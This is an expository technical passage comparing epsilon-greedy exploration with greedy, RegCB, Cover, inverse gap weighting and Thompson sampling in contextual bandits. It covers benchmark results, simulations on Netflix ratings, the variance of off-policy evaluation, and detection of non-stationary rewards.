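Exploration methods are hard to compare on live users because a log of past choices contains rewards only for the actions that were taken. Bietti and colleagues avoided this problem by turning more than 500 classification datasets into contextual bandit problems. Each example's features are the context, and the possible labels are the actions. The learner picks a label and receives feedback only on whether that label was right.

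The score on each dataset was the average loss over the whole run, so exploration mistakes counted in full. One method beat another if its loss was significantly lower in an approximate test at the 5 per cent level. The researchers chose each method's settings on 200 datasets and compared the methods on the other 330, tuning only the learning rate separately for each dataset. For epsilon-greedy they chose ε = 0.02, the lowest of the three rates they tried.

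Epsilon-greedy lost to all four of its main competitors, which were the purely greedy learner, RegCB, Cover-NU and bagging. RegCB is based on upper confidence bounds. Cover-NU trains several policies to disagree with one another and explores only among the actions they choose. Bagging approximates Thompson sampling with models trained on random resamples of the data. The table gives epsilon-greedy's losses minus its wins, with the share of datasets in brackets.

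| Opponent | All 330 datasets | 89 with 3 or more actions | 36 with 10 or more actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 54 (16%) | 18 (20%) | 7 (19%) |
| RegCB | 68 (21%) | 25 (28%) | 9 (25%) |
| Cover-NU | 57 (17%) | 26 (29%) | 13 (36%) |
| Bagging | 17 (5%) | 6 net wins | 9 net wins |

Only the results against Cover-NU get steadily worse as the number of actions grows. However, 36 datasets are too few to say much about the last column. Bagging does badly with many actions, possibly because resampling adds noise to its models.

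Epsilon-greedy and the greedy learner did not differ significantly on 259 of the 324 held-out datasets with one correct label per example. Epsilon-greedy won on 6 of the rest and lost on 59. Many of the datasets were probably too small to show a difference. Suppose there are two labels and the greedy choice is right 90 per cent of the time. A random choice is right half the time, so exploring on 2 per cent of steps adds 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 to the average loss. The test can detect a difference of about 0.007 with 10,000 examples, but with 1,000 the difference must be about 0.022. On the 43 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, epsilon-greedy lost to the greedy learner 34 more times than it won, a margin equal to 79 per cent of those datasets.

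### Removing the uniform draws

A learner with a constant ε also loses reward because it never stops exploring, so these results do not isolate the harm from testing implausible actions. Two other comparisons by Bietti and colleagues come closer to isolating it. Active epsilon-greedy, which limits the random draws to plausible actions, beat the ordinary version on 37 datasets and lost on 2, with ε = 0.02 in both. It still lost to the greedy learner on 33 datasets and beat it on 10.

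The other comparison is between Cover-NU and the original Cover method, which adds some uniform exploration over all actions. Cover-NU won by 159 to 10, but the two methods used different estimators for the losses of untried actions. In a second set of runs with the same estimator, Cover-NU won by 170 to 6, although one other setting still differed. On a collection of news articles with 103 possible topics, the average loss was 0.570 for Cover and 0.215 for Cover-NU. Epsilon-greedy had a loss of 0.230 on the same articles, so a small amount of uniform exploration did little harm even with 103 actions.

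### Why the greedy learner did so well

Bietti and colleagues suggest that the variety of contexts gave the greedy learner enough exploration. The model predicts different labels for different examples, so it tries most labels at some point. Random tie-breaking and noise from updating the model after every example may also have helped.

The datasets were also easy to explore. Of the 525 datasets with one correct label per example, 404 have only two labels. In all 525, only one action per example earns a reward, so a reward of 1 proves that the learner chose the best action. A click on an ad doesn't prove that the ad was the best choice, since a different ad might have had a higher chance of a click. The simulated problems therefore contain few of the closely matched actions that make exploration necessary.

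The greedy learner's lead depended on how the researchers coded the losses. In the results above, a right answer counts as −1 and a wrong one as 0. Coding them as 0 and 1 instead leaves the problem unchanged but affects how the models learn, because they start by predicting 0 for every action. When Bietti and colleagues chose the best settings for each dataset separately, the greedy learner's net lead over epsilon-greedy was 58 with the −1/0 coding and 5 with the 0/1 coding.

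Foster and colleagues repeated the experiment on 516 of the datasets in 2020, using the second coding and the best settings for each dataset. This time epsilon-greedy did about as well as the greedy learner, but it lost far more often than it won against every method that explored more selectively. The table again gives losses minus wins. The two-action column is their total for all datasets minus their total for those with three or more actions.

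| Opponent | Two actions (about 400 datasets) | Three or more actions (about 115) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2 (0%) | 6 net wins |
| Cover | 89 (22%) | 33 (29%) |
| RegCB | 82 (20%) | 40 (35%) |
| SquareCB (inverse gap weighting) | 24 (6%) | 45 (39%) |
| AdaCB (the same with elimination) | 53 (13%) | 58 (50%) |

This is better evidence that epsilon-greedy's disadvantage grows with the number of actions, especially against the two methods that use inverse gap weighting. It probably overstates their advantage somewhat, because picking the best settings for each dataset favours methods with many settings, and AdaCB had 36 combinations.

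Neither experiment tests changing rewards, because the researchers shuffled each dataset into a random order. The scores also leave out any value the data might have later. Bietti and colleagues mention both limits, which matter to the case for uniform exploration.

### New items at Netflix

Che and McInerney study a problem in which uniform exploration does well. A platform releases K new items and has to learn quickly which users will like which item. Users arrive in batches, for example one a day, and the platform updates its model only after each batch. The run may last a week or two.

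They simulated this with a model trained on about three million real Netflix ratings. The model represents each user and each film with 128 numbers. It calculates a user's expected rating by multiplying each of the user's numbers by the film's corresponding number and adding the results. The learner knew the users' numbers but not those of the new films. They ran 1,000 problems with randomly chosen films for each setting. The table shows the average regret for 5,000 users arriving in ten equal batches.

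| Method | 5 items | 10 items | 15 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant ε | 0.065 | 0.127 | 0.186 |
| Random for the first batch, then greedy | 0.040 | 0.062 | 0.085 |
| Optimised uniform schedule | 0.037 | 0.061 | 0.085 |
| Batched Thompson sampling | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.209 |

The optimised schedule still draws items uniformly when it explores, but it uses a new exploration rate for each batch. The program starts from a rough prior for the films' numbers and simulates how far a given set of rates would move the estimates. The more the estimates are likely to move, the more a later greedy choice can gain. The program adjusts the rates to minimise expected regret over the remaining batches, and repeats the calculation after each batch.

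Almost all of the improvement over a constant ε came from exploring early. Before the first batch, the learner has no data on the new items, so a greedy recommendation is no better than a random one and exploring sacrifices no reward. There is also no evidence yet that any item is unlikely to be the best, so a uniform draw wastes no trials. Thompson sampling could not have ruled out an item during the batch, because it would have had no results until the batch ended.

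With a constant ε of 0.1, only 50 of the first 500 users would be in the exploration group, and the learner would still be exploring in the last batch, when exploring no longer helps. The learner in these experiments also trained only on the exploration group, which makes a small ε look worse, but Che and McInerney report that including the other users' data did not change the results qualitatively.

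Thompson sampling explored too much. Its choices do not depend on how many users remain, so it keeps exploring until its posterior has narrowed, which takes a long time here. With 15 films, the first batch gives each film about 33 ratings. That is too few to determine 128 numbers, so the random draws from the posterior probably still varied widely. Che and McInerney found that the difference between the methods shrank in longer runs with equal batches.

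Exploring only in the first batch works poorly if that batch is small. When the first batch contained 2 per cent of the 5,000 users, this rule's regret with 15 items rose from 0.085 to 0.232. The optimised schedule's regret was 0.157. A learner that explored for a set number of users and then stopped did better, with a regret of 0.104, but the researchers chose the best of several exploration budgets for it after seeing the results.

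Che and McInerney tested at most 15 items, so their study doesn't show what to do with a large catalogue. With 1,000 new items, a first batch of 500 random recommendations would leave at least half of them untried, and all 5,000 users would provide an average of only five trials per item. The learner would have to share information between items or ignore most of them. The simulated ratings also came from the same kind of linear model that the learner used, and real ratings would fit that model less well.

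### Evaluating other policies from the logs

Uniform trials can also be useful after the run. Suppose an engineer has a year of logs from one advertising policy and wants to know how many clicks a new policy would have received. The logs show the result of the new policy's choice only on visits where the old policy showed the same ad. Inverse propensity scoring corrects for this by dividing the reward from each of these visits by the probability with which the old policy chose that ad. A click on an ad that the old policy showed to one visitor in a hundred then counts as a hundred clicks.

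Epsilon-greedy makes these probabilities easy to record and keeps them all above zero. If some are zero, the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, if the old policy never showed an ad, the logs contain no clicks on it, and reweighting can't make up for the missing data. Aouali notes that this bias is a particular problem with large action sets, where the old policy may cover only a small fraction of the actions.

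The estimate becomes less accurate as K grows, because when the new policy would choose a non-greedy ad, epsilon-greedy shows that ad with probability ε/K.

1. The visit contributes K/ε to the estimate if the old policy showed the ad and the visitor clicked, which has probability μ·ε/K. Otherwise it contributes 0.
2. The average contribution is therefore μ, so the estimate is correct on average.
3. The average squared contribution is (K/ε)²·μ·ε/K = μK/ε. Subtracting the square of the mean gives a variance of μK/ε − μ².
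4. Over n visits, the standard error is about √(μK/(εn)).

For a click rate of 5 per cent and ε = 0.1, this gives:

| Actions | Weight K/ε | Standard error after a million visits | Visits for a standard error of 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.002 | 800,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.007 | 8 million |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.022 | 80 million |
| 1,000,000 | 10 million | 0.71 | 80 billion |

With a thousand ads, an estimate based on a million visits has an error nearly half as large as the click rate. The table assumes that the new policy never agrees with the old greedy choice. If they differ on only 5 per cent of visits, about a twentieth as many visits are needed, so logs from epsilon-greedy are most useful for testing small changes. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (2022) also warns that the weights can grow in proportion to the number of actions.

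A common improvement is the doubly robust estimator, which starts from a model's predicted reward and uses the weights only to correct the prediction error. *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* (2023) is about adapting it to many actions. How much it helps depends on the rewards. If the click rate is 5 per cent, even a perfect prediction of that rate leaves a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 in each click, so the total variance falls by only about 5 per cent. With a click rate of 95 per cent, it would fall by a factor of twenty.

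Bietti and colleagues used the logs from their own experiment to estimate the loss of a policy that picks labels uniformly at random, which is known to be exactly 1 − 1/K. Epsilon-greedy's logs gave very good estimates, especially on the larger datasets. The greedy learner, RegCB and Cover-NU lost least while learning, but their logs gave poor estimates.

A random policy is an extreme test, as Bietti and colleagues acknowledge, since nobody would want to deploy it. If an engineer only needs to compare policies that choose promising actions, inverse gap weighting and Boltzmann exploration give those actions more trials and also provide known, positive probabilities. The uniform draw has the advantage when nobody knows which policies will need testing, because it minimizes the largest possible weight for a given total amount of exploration.

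A designer can get this protection separately by setting a minimum exploration rate. Che and McInerney tested a minimum of 5 per cent with ten items. For 5,000 users in equal batches, the minimum raised the optimised schedule's regret by about a fifth, from 0.061 to 0.074.

The logs also help train the next version of a model. At Pinterest, Hao and colleagues compared training with and without the randomly chosen ad versions, keeping the amount of data the same. Compared with a system without personalised selection, their model improved one standard measure of prediction quality by 0.171 per cent with the exploration data and 0.164 per cent without it, so the exploration data accounted for only about 4 per cent of the gain. They did not report a live test of this change, so its effect on clicks is unknown.

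### Noticing that an action has improved

Epsilon-greedy can detect when an action improves, unlike a method that has stopped trying that action. But it tries each non-greedy action only about once in K/ε steps, and including old rewards in its averages delays it further. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* proves that epsilon-greedy with ordinary averages can lose at least T/8 in reward over T steps after a single change, whatever the value of ε. In the proof's example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1/2 and the others give 0, until action 2 starts giving 1 halfway through the run.

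Suppose there are ten actions, ε = 0.1 and 20,000 steps. By the time of the change, the learner has seen about 100 zeros from action 2. The average for action 2 reaches 1/2 only after an equal number of ones, and the learner randomly picks that action about once every 100 steps. It therefore needs roughly 10,000 steps to switch, which is all that remain. Raising ε does not shorten the delay, because the learner sees ones more often after the change but has also seen proportionally more zeros before it.

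A learner that forgets old data can use its random trials much better. If it averaged only the last ten trials of each action, six rewards of 1 would be enough to put action 2 ahead, which would take about 600 steps. But averages over ten trials are very noisy when rewards are random, so the learner would often switch actions for no good reason.

Another approach combines a standard bandit method with a test for changes in the rewards. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (*Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, 2025) run a method such as UCB most of the time, but force it to try each of the K actions once in every block of about K/α steps, where α is the fraction of steps that are forced. A statistical test checks every action's rewards and restarts the learner when it detects a change. The forced trials are necessary because UCB tries poor actions so rarely that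 the test could otherwise take time proportional to the length of the run to collect enough data.

The best rate α balances two costs. Forced trials lose about αT in total. The test needs on the order of log T trials of an action to detect a change, which takes (K/α)·log T steps, so N changes cost about N·(K/α)·log T. The two are equal when

α = √(K·N·log T / T)

and the total is then of order √(K·N·T·log T), close to the best possible. With five changes in a million steps, this gives a rate of about 2.6 per cent for ten actions and 26 per cent for a thousand, leaving out constants. Since the number of changes is usually unknown, Huang and colleagues start with a low rate and raise it after each change they detect. The analysis assumes that the changes are far enough apart to detect one at a time, although in their simulations the method also worked when some were not.

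In this method, trials of implausible actions are useful because an action that looks bad now may improve later. *Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024) also pairs a change detector with forced exploration, but reduces the exploration rate over time. This approach doesn't require knowing the number of changes, and in simulations it generally led to lower regret than traditional uniform exploration.

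### Simplicity in production

Epsilon-greedy also has practical advantages that regret bounds don't measure. It needs no confidence interval or posterior, so engineers can replace the prediction model without redesigning the exploration. It also works unchanged when feedback arrives in batches. Che and McInerney say that recommendation systems still use uniform exploration because of engineering constraints and because it is compatible with any prediction model.

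Hao and colleagues likewise chose epsilon-greedy to limit serving cost and delay and to keep the system easy to monitor. Pinterest's system has to score several versions of every candidate ad before it knows which ad will win the slot, so the number of requests can approach a billion per second. At that scale, an extra calculation for each version would add a lot of computation. The system removes unpromising versions before the main model scores the rest, and the random draw comes last, so it probably chooses from a short list. This avoids much of the waste of exploring a full catalogue uniformly.

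Simplicity is a weaker reason to choose epsilon-greedy over methods that are almost as simple. Inverse gap weighting needs only one formula applied to the predicted rewards, which a system like Pinterest's already computes. It has a parameter to tune, but so does epsilon-greedy. Che and McInerney report that companies often set the exploration rate by habit or improvisation. In their simulations, the choice of when to explore changed the regret by a factor of about two.
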